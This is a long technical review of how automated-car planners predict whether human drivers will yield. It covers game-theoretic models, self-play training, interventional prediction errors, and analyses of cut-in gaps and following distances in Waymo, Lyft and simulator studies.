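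Schwarting and colleagues tested the method on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The table gives the mean squared error in the predicted positions, relative to a model in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Prediction model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No interaction between drivers | 1.000 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each driver | 0.821 |
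| Game with the angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The error fell by 25% in total. About 5 percentage points of this came from modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers, but most came from the angles.

It is less clear that the angle measures a driver's character. In one merge, a driver appeared egoistic while leaving no room, more prosocial while dropping back, and egoistic again once the other car was in. People's values don't change twice in a few seconds, so the angle may partly summarize what the driver is doing at the moment. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than drivers already in the lane, but they may have pushed harder only because they were running out of road.

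The estimate of whether a driver will yield also tends to become reliable late. In a simulated merge, it was unreliable until the automated car neared the end of its lane and the two cars began to compete for space. How someone drives on an empty stretch of road reveals little about whether they will yield.

In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) gave the car a reward for reducing its uncertainty about a human driver's style or attention, so it inches forward at a junction to see whether it can go. Human drivers do much the same, but getting information this way makes a small demand on the other driver.

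### Training against simulated partners

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a model of the human driver. A program tries actions in simulation, receives a reward for the results and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. It still needs other road users to practise with, and in self-play these are controlled by copies of the same program, so they improve as it does.

A team at Carnegie Mellon University used self-play to train cars for a street where parked cars leave too little room for two oncoming cars to pass each other. No traffic rule determines who should wait. Christoph Killing, who led the work, told Tech Briefs that two cars optimized only for safety will both pull over. The team gave each car a random level of cooperativeness between 0 and 0.5. At 0, a car was rewarded only for its own speed, and at 0.5, its reward didn't depend on which car made progress first.

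Each car knew only its own level of cooperativeness. Its network received several recent observations, so it could learn to judge the other car's level from how that car moved. It would go if the other car slowed down and wait if the other car drove straight into the narrow stretch. At the best-performing cooperativeness setting, the cars got past each other more than 99% of the time. They had more trouble when both were very selfish or both very cooperative. The team had not tested the program with human drivers, so the 99% shows only that it could coordinate with other programs.

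Self-play has since grown greatly. GIGAFLOW, a 2025 self-play system, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which it crashed or left the road. *TerraZero* (2026) used self-play without human demonstrations in procedurally generated simulations, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applied self-play to end-to-end driving, where a single network turns sensor data into driving decisions.

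Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a network on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy it. Over 8 to 10 days it gained the equivalent of 57 years of driving experience. They gave each simulated vehicle a randomly chosen penalty for collisions, so some drivers put avoiding them above everything else while others largely ignored them. This gives the network practice with drivers who don't yield. Vehicles with penalties in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% if the colliding pairs had been chosen at random.

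### What planners do now

Researchers still publish planners based on game theory. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys many of them, including some for motorway ramps, where the merging car has to estimate whether drivers in the main lane are willing to yield. But systems no longer mainly use the reward functions of 2016 or the angles of 2019 to predict whether people will give way.

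Imitating recorded driving is now the dominant approach, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). Engineers often add reinforcement learning afterwards, because a network that only imitates can drift into situations that are missing from its human examples. Many newer networks generate the movements of all the road users in a scene together, and some do so one short step at a time, much as a language model generates text token by token. Rahmani and colleagues report that developers increasingly use imitation learning, reinforcement learning and world models (which predict how a whole scene will develop) in real automated cars as well as in simulators.

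Driving systems that use large networks can represent far more kinds of encounter than a reward function with a few hand-picked features, but they are harder to inspect. An engineer could read the weight on braking in a 2016 planner, but a large network has no single number that shows how often it predicts people will give way. Engineers have to test it in many situations and see when it goes.

### When a model mistakes the car's plan for evidence

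A network that predicts recorded traffic very well can still be wrong about what will happen when the car pushes in. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 encounters between a driver on a main road and one who wants to merge. For the first two seconds, the merging driver only watches. By the end of that time, 300 of the main-road drivers have started to slow down and 700 have not.

| Main-road driver in the first two seconds | Encounters | Merging driver then moved ahead | Main-road driver let them in |
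|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed down | 300 | 270 | 270 |
| Kept speed | 700 | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 288 |

An automated car arrives at the same merge, and its planner evaluates a path that waits two seconds and then moves ahead. In the recordings, 288 of the 300 merging drivers who followed that path got in. A model that predicts the other driver's behavior from the car's whole path would therefore estimate a 96% chance of success.

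But the merging drivers usually moved ahead because the other driver had already slowed down. If the car carries out the plan regardless, only 30% of the drivers it meets will have slowed. The other 70% will have kept their speed, and the recordings suggest that 18 in 30 of those would then let it in. The correct prediction is

$$P(\text{yield}\mid do(\text{move}))=0.3\times1+0.7\times0.6=0.72$$

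The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that the car makes the move whatever the other driver has done. The chance that the driver won't let the car in is 28%, seven times what the model predicts. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) showed that this error affects models of the kind Tolstaya and colleagues proposed. Treating the car's plan as an observation amounts to assuming that the other driver knows the plan in advance.

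In one simulation, two cars approach a point where their paths cross. Both start 15 metres away, the human-driven car at 8 metres per second and the automated car at 5, so the automated car would normally yield. One path available to its planner is to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second. Conditioned on the automated car taking this path, the model predicts that the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the automated car is forced to follow the path, some simulated humans keep going, and those who yield start to slow down much later than predicted.

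Tang and colleagues then looked for the error in Trajectron++, at the time a leading prediction model, using real driving data. They split the car's next 6 seconds of movement into three parts and measured how much each part helped the model predict what other road users did in the first 2 seconds. The last two parts shouldn't have helped, because nobody can react to a movement that hasn't happened yet, but on average each contributed nearly a third as much as the first. When they blocked the input that let this information through, their contribution fell to almost zero.

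The uncorrected model did better on one standard measure of accuracy. Knowing the car's path improved its score by 13.4%, compared with 4.8% for the corrected model. The recorded car was responding to the people around it, so its later movements contain clues about what they had done. A competition that ranks models only by how well they predict recordings can therefore reward the error. Tang and colleagues didn't measure how often the error would cause a dangerous decision on the road. They expect its effects to show up only in highly interactive situations, which are a small share of traffic.

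A car that keeps updating its plan is partly protected if a driver doesn't give way. After two seconds, it can detect that the driver hasn't slowed and give up the merge. But if it sped up because it predicted the driver would let it in, it may have used much of the road it needed to stop.

One way to fix the model is to generate everyone's movements step by step, with the plan setting the car's own movements. At each step, the other drivers can respond only to what has already happened. This works if the model has all the relevant information. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) explains that ordinary recordings are enough to predict an action's effect if they cover the relevant situations and actions and nothing unobserved influences both the action and its outcome.

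On the road, that condition often fails. A recorded driver may have moved in because the other driver waved, and the recording may not include the wave. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes the resulting error in sequence models, which include language models. A model that treats its own action as evidence about the hidden cause wrongly predicts what will happen next. After moving in, a driving model could predict that the other driver will act like one who had waved, because the people who made that move in the recordings had usually seen a wave.

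Correct reasoning also can't make up for missing examples. The 60% in the calculation above comes from only 30 encounters. If none of the recorded drivers had moved ahead of someone who was keeping speed, the recordings would give no direct evidence of what happens then. *WhatIf* (2026) notes more generally that data from a policy that always does the same thing in a given situation contain no evidence about the alternatives. Tang and colleagues recommend a detector for plans unlike those in the training data, so that the planner doesn't choose a bold move just because the model is wrong about it.

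### Drivers who haven't seen the car

Best-response planning avoids this mistake by calculating how the driver would react to each plan, but it assumes that the driver knows the plan and responds perfectly. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object that this treats the driver as a follower who accommodates whatever the car decides and never tries to influence it. The driver would also have to observe or exactly predict the car's future path, which is realistic only over very short periods. They warn that planning this way can make the car too aggressive.

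A short delay in a driver's reaction can greatly increase how hard they have to brake. In the earlier example of a left turn into a 3-second gap, the oncoming driver reacted after one second and had to brake at about 2.9 metres per second squared. If the driver is looking at a phone and reacts after two seconds, the braking needed rises to about 7.3, which is an emergency stop. After two and a half seconds it is over 14, more than an ordinary car can manage. A planner that assumes the driver is watching would treat all three cases alike.

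Fisac and colleagues let the two drivers influence each other over a 5-second horizon, and they allow the human to make mistakes. In their model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the driver:

$$P(b)=\frac{e^{Q(b)}}{\sum_{b'}e^{Q(b')}}$$

where *b* is one of the actions open to the driver, *Q*(*b*) is how much its result is worth to the driver given what the automated car is doing, and the sum runs over all the driver's options. If a driver can only brake or carry on, and braking is worth 3 more, the driver brakes about 95% of the time. A best-response model would predict 100%.

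This is more realistic when the options are close in value, but it can still underestimate inattention. If braking is worth 10 more than carrying on, the formula predicts that the driver will fail to brake about once in 22,000 encounters. That makes sense for a driver who is weighing the options, since people are less likely to choose wrongly when the stakes are high. But if 1 driver in 50 is looking elsewhere and hasn't seen the car, about 1 in 50 may fail to brake in time, however bad the crash would be. A planner therefore needs a separate estimate of whether the driver is paying attention.

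Sadigh describes a version of the 2016 planner that doesn't merge ahead of a driver who seems distracted. This is a sensible precaution if the car can detect distraction reliably. Distraction is hard to detect through a reflective windscreen, and the car may have only a second or two to decide.

### Conventions that people don't share

In self-play, a program practices with partners that react to it, but they are usually copies of itself. This works well in chess, where a strong player can beat any opponent. On the road, a driver also has to follow the same conventions as everyone else, and a reward for arriving safely does not steer a program toward the conventions that people use.

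Sisask and colleagues tested the network trained on the map of Tartu in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. In 59% of them, the car on the main road yielded. There were no collisions, because both cars ran the same network. When the researchers hid the lines, the outcome changed in only one encounter, so the network had apparently not learned to use them.

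This failure happened partly because the reward included no penalty for ignoring the lines. But it would be dangerous among human drivers, who expect the side-road car to wait. Sisask and colleagues say one of the network's failures was relying too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. When they tested the network in other simulators, where ordinary driving programs controlled the other cars, it sometimes pulled into another vehicle's lane and was hit from the side or behind. It also got stuck facing an oncoming car when it was overtaking and both cars stopped.

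The network behaved differently towards pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped 14% of the time, passed behind the pedestrian 71% of the time and drove across in front 15% of the time. The pedestrians in training followed fixed paths and never reacted to cars, so the network could not learn that real pedestrians often wait. If it had trained with pedestrians who sometimes waited, it might have learned to take priority from them more often.

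Cornelisse and colleagues call such self-taught habits "alien" and measured how badly these habits fit with human driving. They trained a program by self-play, with a simple reward for reaching its destination without crashing or leaving the road. Its collision rate was 1.0% when it drove among copies of itself and 2.7% when the other road users followed recorded human paths. In the test with human paths, the program was at fault in 2.1% of scenes.

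They then added a small amount of recorded driving. They first trained a network, called the anchor, to imitate the recordings. During self-play, they penalised the program for departing from it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. In the second, τ and π_θ are the probabilities that the anchor and the program give to each action after an observation *o*. *D*_KL measures how much these probabilities differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The at-fault collision rate fell from 2.1% to 0.7% with only 30 minutes of recordings.

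The program also became less pushy. In the researchers' videos it left more space, cut in less and yielded at junctions. It took about 6.4 seconds to finish a scene rather than 3.8. *SPACeR* (2025) used a similar approach with a large model of human driving as the anchor. GIGAFLOW's developers had instead tried to get natural driving by tuning nine reward terms.

The recorded people in these tests can't react to the program. If it pulls out in front of one of them, that person keeps going, even though a real driver might have braked. The tests therefore probably overstate how often a pushy program would crash on a real road, and they can't show how people would respond to it. For the same reason, they are good at exposing programs that rely too much on people giving way. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the improved program on 200 especially difficult interactive scenes, where its at-fault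 collision rate was still 2.1% to 2.8%.

### How a fleet changes its own data

Anchoring a program to human driving helps only if people treat the automated car as they treat each other. They may instead take smaller gaps in front of it, which Song assumed and researchers have tried to measure in recorded traffic. Suppose that in the merging example, drivers who have kept their speed let the car in only 30% of the time, instead of 60%, because they know it will back down. Its overall chance of getting in then falls from 72% to 51%, a drop that could not be predicted from data on how human drivers treat each other.

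Data from the fleet's own cars are more relevant, but they depend on how the cars drive. If a car never moves ahead until the other driver has slowed down, its logs can't show how drivers who keep their speed would respond if it went first. If it often pushes in, its logs will include many cases of drivers braking. A model trained on those logs might predict that people yield readily, when many of them had no safe alternative. A planner that uses the model would push in more, and the next logs would include even more braking.

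The process can also correct mistakes. If a car in the merging example acted on the 96% prediction and moved ahead in all 1,000 encounters, drivers would let it in about 720 times. Engineers who compared this with the prediction would see that the model was badly wrong. They would need to record failed attempts as carefully as successful ones, and to measure imposed braking to tell willing drivers from those who had to brake hard. But finding the error this way would mean about 280 failed merges on public roads.

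Even the data researchers use to represent human driving may include some of this influence. Every scene in the Waymo dataset contains the self-driving car that recorded it, so some of the people in the scene may have been reacting to it. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their anchor only on that car's path, because it is usually the most accurately recorded. If software was driving the car in some scenes, the anchor learned partly from another automated driver.

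A change in the fleet's behaviour can make old data misleading. If a company makes its cars more assertive, its earlier logs will show how people treated cars that usually held back. The model will have no examples of drivers pulling out in front of the new version, still expecting it to wait, until some drivers do so.

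## Recorded traffic: the gaps people take in front of automated cars

Song's model assumes that drivers accept smaller gaps in front of an automated car because they expect it to brake. Automated cars record the traffic around them, so researchers can check this by comparing the gaps drivers accept when they cut in ahead of the recording car and ahead of nearby human-driven cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) did this with the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. They found a median gap of 7.58 metres ahead of Waymo's cars and 9.57 metres ahead of human-driven ones. The gaps were smaller ahead of Waymo's cars, as Song assumed, but some of the study's numbers conflict with each other, and drivers may have had other reasons to leave less room.

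### How the study compared cut-ins

Alhuraish and colleagues kept 25,906 scenes in which the Waymo car drove at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) or more for at least five seconds in a row. A program searched these scenes for cars that moved over from the next lane and ended up ahead of another vehicle. A lane change counted only if it took between 0.5 and 6 seconds and the front of the car cutting in was within 25 metres of the vehicle behind when it crossed over. The program found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles within 75 metres of it.

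The gap in this study is the distance from the rear bumper of the car cutting in to the front bumper of the vehicle behind, measured when the car cutting in crosses into the lane. This distance covers only the back part of the space the driver moved into. The speeds and gaps in the table are medians.

| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
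| Gap when the vehicle behind was doing 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Share of gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Share of gaps from 5 m to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Share of gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Speed lost by the vehicle behind in the next 2 s | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

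The two groups overlap a great deal. If you pick one cut-in at random from each group, the gap ahead of the Waymo car is shorter about 57% of the time. The difference barely shrank, to 1.74 metres, among cut-ins where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h (291 in one group and 1,007 in the other), so it isn't just a result of the Waymo car travelling faster.

Gaps under 5 metres were less common ahead of the Waymo car, even though the median gap there was shorter. If every driver had simply become willing to leave two metres less, these small gaps would have been more common too. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the car's reliable braking prevents them from lasting. The speed filter is a simpler possible explanation. Only the Waymo car had to keep moving at 18 km/h, so a human-driven car in the comparison group could be crawling in a queue, where drivers routinely squeeze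 into gaps of a few metres. But the filter can't easily explain the Waymo car's shorter median, since slow traffic should shorten the gaps in the human group.

### Numbers that conflict

The study also reports the smallest distance between the two vehicles during each lane change. The period it covers should include the moment of entry, so for any cut-in *i* the smallest distance *d*ᵢ can't be larger than the gap at entry *g*ᵢ, and the same must hold for the medians:

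$$d_i\le g_i\ \text{for every } i\quad\Rightarrow\quad \operatorname{median}(d)\le\operatorname{median}(g)$$

The reported medians break this rule. The median smallest distance is 12.10 metres in front of the Waymo car and 13.21 metres in front of human-driven cars, which is 4.5 and 3.6 metres more than the median gaps at entry. The extra distance is close to the length of a car, so the program may have measured the smallest distance between the centres of the vehicles rather than between their bumpers. If so, the gaps at entry could still be right. But the smallest distance differs by only 1.1 metres between the two groups.

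The lane changes are also implausibly quick. The median duration is 0.6 seconds in both groups, while the example the study presents as representative took 2.5 seconds. A car that moved from the lane line to the middle of the lane, roughly 1.8 metres, in 0.6 seconds would average 3 metres per second sideways, which is a violent swerve. The program may have stopped timing long before the cars settled in the lane.

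The study may also have counted some cars that weren't changing lanes. It measures positions relative to the direction the Waymo car was pointing when the other car entered the lane. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, the road 25 metres ahead is offset sideways by 25² / (2 × 200), or about 1.6 metres. A car following the bend in the next lane could therefore look as though it had moved over, unless the program used the map to locate the lanes. The study doesn't report whether the program did this.

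Some cut-ins may also have been counted more than once. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset as about 104,000 recordings of 20 seconds each, 70% of them for training. The roughly 500,000 training scenes of 9 seconds come from these 73,000 or so training recordings. That is almost seven scenes per recording, and only two fit into 20 seconds without overlapping, so many scenes must overlap. Alhuraish and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates. If they counted the same cut-in in several scenes, they had less evidence than the sample sizes suggest, and the probability they report of getting such a difference by chance, about 6 in 100 million, is too low.

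Most of these problems affect both groups, and none would clearly produce a shorter gap ahead of the Waymo car, but they make a difference of two metres hard to trust. The figure for human-driven cars is also uncertain. Alhuraish and colleagues cite earlier research on more than 3,000 lane changes among human drivers that found a median gap of about 8 metres, which is closer to their result for the Waymo car than to their result for human-driven cars.

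The study can't show how often people cut in, either, because its dataset isn't a random sample of traffic. Waymo's engineers searched a much larger archive for interesting encounters, including merges, lane changes and vehicles that came close to each other. There were 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human-driven cars as ahead of the Waymo car. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest this is because the Waymo car keeps a larger following gap, which leaves fewer opportunities, but a larger gap should leave more room to cut in. The ratio is also unsurprising because each scene contains one Waymo car and often many other vehicles. If there were more than 4.5 eligible human-driven cars per scene, people cut in ahead of each of them less often than ahead of the Waymo car.

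The program also recorded only the gaps drivers took, not those they turned down. The two medians therefore depend partly on how much room drivers had, and can't serve as the two critical gaps in Song's formula.

### Shorter gaps that were growing

In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car, the car cutting in was at least as fast as the Waymo. One passage in the study by Alhuraish and colleagues swaps the two cars, but the speeds they report fit only this reading. A faster car in front is pulling away from the Waymo, yet they interpret the larger speed difference as drivers closing in on the Waymo faster, and take this as a sign of exploitation.

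This makes a short gap much less demanding. If a driver moves in 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo car and is 6.9 km/h faster, the gap grows by 1.9 metres every second. It grows by 1.1 metres every second if a driver moves in 9.57 metres ahead of a human-driven car and is 3.8 km/h faster. If all the vehicles hold their speeds, the two gaps are equal after about 2.3 seconds. The speed-matched comparison doesn't account for this, because it matched the speed of the vehicle behind, not the difference in speed between the two vehicles.

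Drivers may have been faster because they were overtaking a cautious car. Waymo first released its motion data in March 2021 (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2022, *Sharing the Road*), so the recordings long predate the more assertive driving that The Wall Street Journal described in 2025. Waymo's perception data, first released in August 2019, show how its cars drove in that period. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, used them to measure time headway, the number of seconds between two successive vehicles passing the same point. The curves they fitted give a median of about 3.5 seconds for Waymo's cars and 2.7 for human drivers. The cars also responded more slowly to changes in the traffic ahead. A driver stuck behind or beside such a car has good reason to pass it, and may pull back in soon after clearing it.

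The typical cut-in also caused very little braking. The Waymo car lost 2.4 km/h over the next two seconds, an average deceleration of about 0.34 metres per second squared. For human-driven cars, the figure was about 0.20. Both are far below the 2.9 that the left turn into a 3-second gap forced on the oncoming driver in the earlier example. They are also evidence against Song's assumption that human drivers keep their speed when someone cuts in. But medians don't show whether a small number of drivers forced the Waymo car to brake hard, and those cases matter most for exploitation.

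### How closely people follow

Far more research has looked at people driving behind automated cars, and its results are mixed. Hu and colleagues compared 274 cases of a human driver following a Waymo car with 1,032 of a human driver following another human. Headways were similar, although people stopped closer behind the Waymo car when traffic stopped. The results looked worse for time to collision, which is the distance between two vehicles divided by how fast it is shrinking. Nearly 10% of the values for people behind Waymo cars were under 2 seconds, the highest share of any group, compared with none when a Waymo car was the follower.

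Hu and colleagues concluded that the automated cars drove more safely than people but people drove more dangerously behind them. Chu, Gao, Xu and Liu make a similar claim in the title of their October 2026 paper in Communications Engineering, *Automated vehicles drive safer but induce riskier behavior in human drivers in car-following scenarios*. A difference in time to collision isn't enough to show that automated cars induce risk-taking. If the car ahead slows earlier than a human driver would, the follower can briefly close in on it without deciding to take more risk.

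On highways, Huang and colleagues found that drivers followed Waymo's cars more closely than human-driven ones below 42 km/h and less closely above 103 km/h. Drivers also left 0.78 metres more room to the side when passing a Waymo car, though this figure comes from only 63 passes in total. If drivers had learned that automated cars give way easily, they would have little reason to keep further away from them at high speed.

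Some of the disagreement probably comes from small samples. In *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023) attribute contradictory findings from the Waymo data to small sample sizes. They also say that a study by Wen and others found steadier driving behind Waymo's cars, while Alhuraish and colleagues cite the same study for less steady driving.

Li and colleagues therefore turned to recordings from 20 automated cars that the ride-hailing company Lyft ran for four months on a fixed route in Palo Alto, California. They extracted 29,449 cases of a person following one of these cars and 42,892 of a person following another human driver, over about 15,000 kilometres of driving. Because the route was fixed, both groups drove on the same streets, which makes them easier to compare. However, the results cover only one town and one company's software.

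### Other reasons for shorter headways

Many studies find shorter headways behind automated cars and attribute them to a change in how people drive. For example, *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* used Lyft's data and an older set of human traffic recordings. It found that headways behind automated cars were shorter on average and varied less, and interpreted this as changed behaviour.

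*Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested three other explanations on the Lyft data by comparing similar situations and running simulations. One is that the recordings of the two groups of followers contain different mixes of driving situations. Suppose a driver keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds when cruising and 2.5 seconds when speeding up, whether the car in front is automated or not. If cruising makes up 70% of the recordings behind automated cars and 50% of those behind human drivers, the average headways are 1.8 and 2.0 seconds respectively, with no change in the driver's behaviour.

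In the Lyft recordings, Li and colleagues found that followers spent about 74% of their time responding to the car in front when it was automated and 70% when it was human-driven. A driving-simulator study, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), found a much larger effect of the same kind. When the automated share of trucks rose from 20% to 80%, the share of following time that drivers spent within 1.5 seconds of the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. Drivers followed both cars and trucks as closely as before, but they were behind trucks more often, and they kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars.

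The other two explanations concern the leading car. Human leaders may drive less uniformly than a fleet running the same software, and automated cars may drive differently in general, for instance by changing speed more smoothly. A follower can keep a shorter headway behind a smooth leader without taking more risk. Jiao and colleagues found that all three explanations contributed to the shorter headways, and that a uniform, stable leader was important for keeping them reliably short. A shorter average headway therefore isn't enough to establish changed behaviour, though changed behaviour may still explain part of the difference.

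Lu, Tan and Zhang, in *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, found something similar in Waymo's data. The automated car changed speed less, which made the human driver behind it steadier too. That driver was less sensitive to the need to slow down, but following was no less safe overall. This is consistent with the driver making fewer corrections because the car ahead gave less cause for them.

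### Exploitation or good judgement

Following distances provide little evidence about whether drivers exploit automated cars, because a driver who follows one closely does not take priority from it. That driver relies on the car ahead not to brake suddenly, and a car that drives steadily is less likely to do so.

Cutting in is different because the automated car is behind, and the driver who cuts in relies on it to notice the lane change and slow down if necessary. Alhuraish and colleagues consider two explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may deliberately take gaps that a human driver would contest by speeding up or sounding the horn. Or they may have recognised, perhaps without thinking about it, that a car that brakes smoothly and reliably is less dangerous to pull in front of. Both explanations can apply to the same driver, who may take advantage of the automated car because they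 correctly believe it will brake.

The driver may be responding to the car's reliable braking or to the fact that it doesn't compete for space. One way to test this is to compare the gap the driver leaves in front of the car with the gap they would leave in front of a human who brakes just as reliably but sometimes refuses to let people in. If the gaps are the same, the driver is responding to the reliable braking. If the driver leaves more room for the human, they are responding to the car's not competing. The recordings don't allow this comparison, because Waymo's cars at the time combined both qualities and the human drivers around them varied in both.

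The evidence for deliberate exploitation in these recordings is weak. Most of the gaps were growing, the imposed braking was usually slight, and the shortest gaps were rarer ahead of the automated car. Alhuraish and colleagues find support for exploitation in a Dutch field test, *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, in which 18 people accepted smaller gaps in front of a car presented as automated. Drivers exploiting the car would do this, but so would drivers who merely trusted its brakes.

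Drivers' beliefs about automated cars do seem to matter. In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), ten people followed an automated car and a human-driven one at up to 60 km/h. When they could tell which was which, some trusted the automated car more, some trusted it less and some made no distinction. When they couldn't, the difference disappeared, as in the field experiments mentioned earlier. This suggests that belief mattered more than the way the car drove, contrary to what one would expect from the Lyft analysis. But ten drivers are too few to rule out a modest effect of driving style. And because drivers reacted in different ways, an average over all of them could hide both a group that exploits automated cars and a group that avoids them.

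A better test would vary the car's appearance and its driving separately. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah used this design in a simulator for *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, where the leading car could look automated or human-driven and could drive in either style. Companies could run a similar test on the road by having a person drive a car with the usual sensors on its roof. If other drivers cut in as closely ahead of that car as they do ahead of automated ones, they are responding to its appearance and what they believe about it. If they leave it more room, they have probably noticed how the software drives.

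To separate trust in the brakes from exploitation, researchers would also need to vary how readily the car lets people in while keeping its braking equally smooth. A software update could provide a natural experiment if it made a company's cars close gaps more often but left their emergency braking unchanged. Drivers who had counted on the cars to back down should leave more room once they notice the change, while those who had trusted only the brakes should adjust less. Researchers would need to know which version each car was running, and Huang and colleagues had no information on whether Waymo changed its software while collecting the data.

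The recordings would also need to include the gaps drivers rejected, how hard the car had to brake for each cut-in and, ideally, several encounters with the same driver. A driver who cuts in closer after seeing the car give way a few times is learning from the car's behavior. To be exploiting the car, the driver would also have to take room that they would have left for a human driver.

### What a planner trained on human traffic would get wrong

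If the study's figures are right, a planner trained only on how people cut in ahead of one another would predict the wrong gaps when driving a car like those in the Waymo recordings. It would predict that 374 of every 1,000 cut-ins leave between 5 and 10 metres, when 589 would. It would also predict that 144 leave less than 5 metres, when only 91 would. Subtracting two metres from every predicted gap would make it overestimate the number under 5 metres even more.

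A car set to slow down whenever the gap is below the human median of 9.57 metres is more likely to brake too much than too little. Alhuraish and colleagues warn that it might not react to a gap of 7.58 metres, which is hard to follow because 7.58 is below the threshold. A rule based only on distance treats a driver who is pulling away the same as one who is slowing down, although the first gap will soon be comfortable and the second may lead to a crash. The planner needs to measure the gap and predict how it will change.

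They also recommend that planners keep at least two metres of extra distance. This gives the car more time to respond to a cut-in, but it also leaves more room for drivers to cut in. If they do, and the car drops back to restore the distance, cut-ins could become more frequent.

Unnecessary braking also affects the driver behind. In city traffic, a planner trained on how people follow one another could overestimate the gap behind it. This hasn't obviously made Waymo's current cars more likely to be hit. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that they were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers in the same areas.

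The planner's most serious mistake could be about its own merges, but cut-in data show only how people take space in front of an automated car, not how often they make space for one. A driver who trusts the car's brakes may cut in close ahead of it and still let it merge as readily as anyone else. A driver who expects the car to back down may neither cut in close nor let it merge as readily. A planner trained on human traffic could therefore overestimate how often people will let it merge, as in the earlier merging example, and even accurate cut-in data wouldn't correct that error.

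## Simulator and test-track studies of cars that yield and cars that do not

Recorded traffic couldn't show whether people were reacting to how automated cars looked or to how they drove. Experimenters can separate the two because they control how the car looks, what people know about it and how readily it gives way. They stage the same encounter many times and change one of these. If people respond differently, the change is probably the reason.

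Experimenters can also test driving that no company could risk on a street, such as never yielding, because a virtual car can't hurt anyone. But participants know they are safe, and they usually encounter the car for less than an hour.

### The same driving with a different label

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* describes a Dutch field test in which 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car presented as automated. The test changed only the car's appearance. The same professional driver drove the car, a Toyota Prius, in every run. For the "automated" runs, the researchers put a fake laser scanner on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel to hide his hands.

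Participants waited in their own cars in a car park beside a straight road. The Prius approached from the right at 40 km/h, and each participant lowered a hand to show the last moment at which they would still have pulled out in front of it. They then followed it for about a kilometre and overtook it when it slowed down. After a practice run, each participant met the unmarked car three times and the marked car six times. Before the last three marked runs, nine participants read a note saying that the self-driving car drove very safely and predicted other road users accurately, while eight read one saying that it could not always detect its surroundings.

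Participants indicated smaller critical gaps for the marked car than for the unmarked one. The table shows the average critical gap for the marked car before and after they read the note.

| Note about the car | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 8.82 s | 7.59 s |
| Unfavourable | 6.72 s | 6.54 s |

After the favourable note, participants were willing to pull out with the car about 14 metres closer. Practice may explain part of this, because the note always came after three marked runs. But the other group had the same practice, and its average fell by only 0.18 seconds. If the unfavourable note had no effect, the favourable one accounts for about a second. However, the groups differed by two seconds before reading the notes, so estimates from eight or nine people are very rough.

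The label mattered only when the marked car, rather than the participant, would have had to brake. Drivers pulled back in sooner after overtaking it, and those who had read the favourable note left 1.3 seconds instead of 1.7. They didn't follow it more closely or pass it with less room to the side. This makes sense if people expected the car to brake well. But participants reported no more trust in the marked car than in the unmarked one, so it isn't clear that trust explains the smaller gaps.

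The statistics also make the effect look more certain than it is. For the marked runs before the note, the researchers report a test value of 5.23, but their test can't produce a value above 3.72 from 18 pairs, so they must have counted repeated runs by the same driver as independent. A comparison using one average per driver gave 3.42, which is possible, but it seems to include the runs after the favourable note. The researchers had also shown participants pictures of how to tell the two versions apart, so some may have guessed the purpose. Lowering a hand is also much less of a commitment than pulling out.

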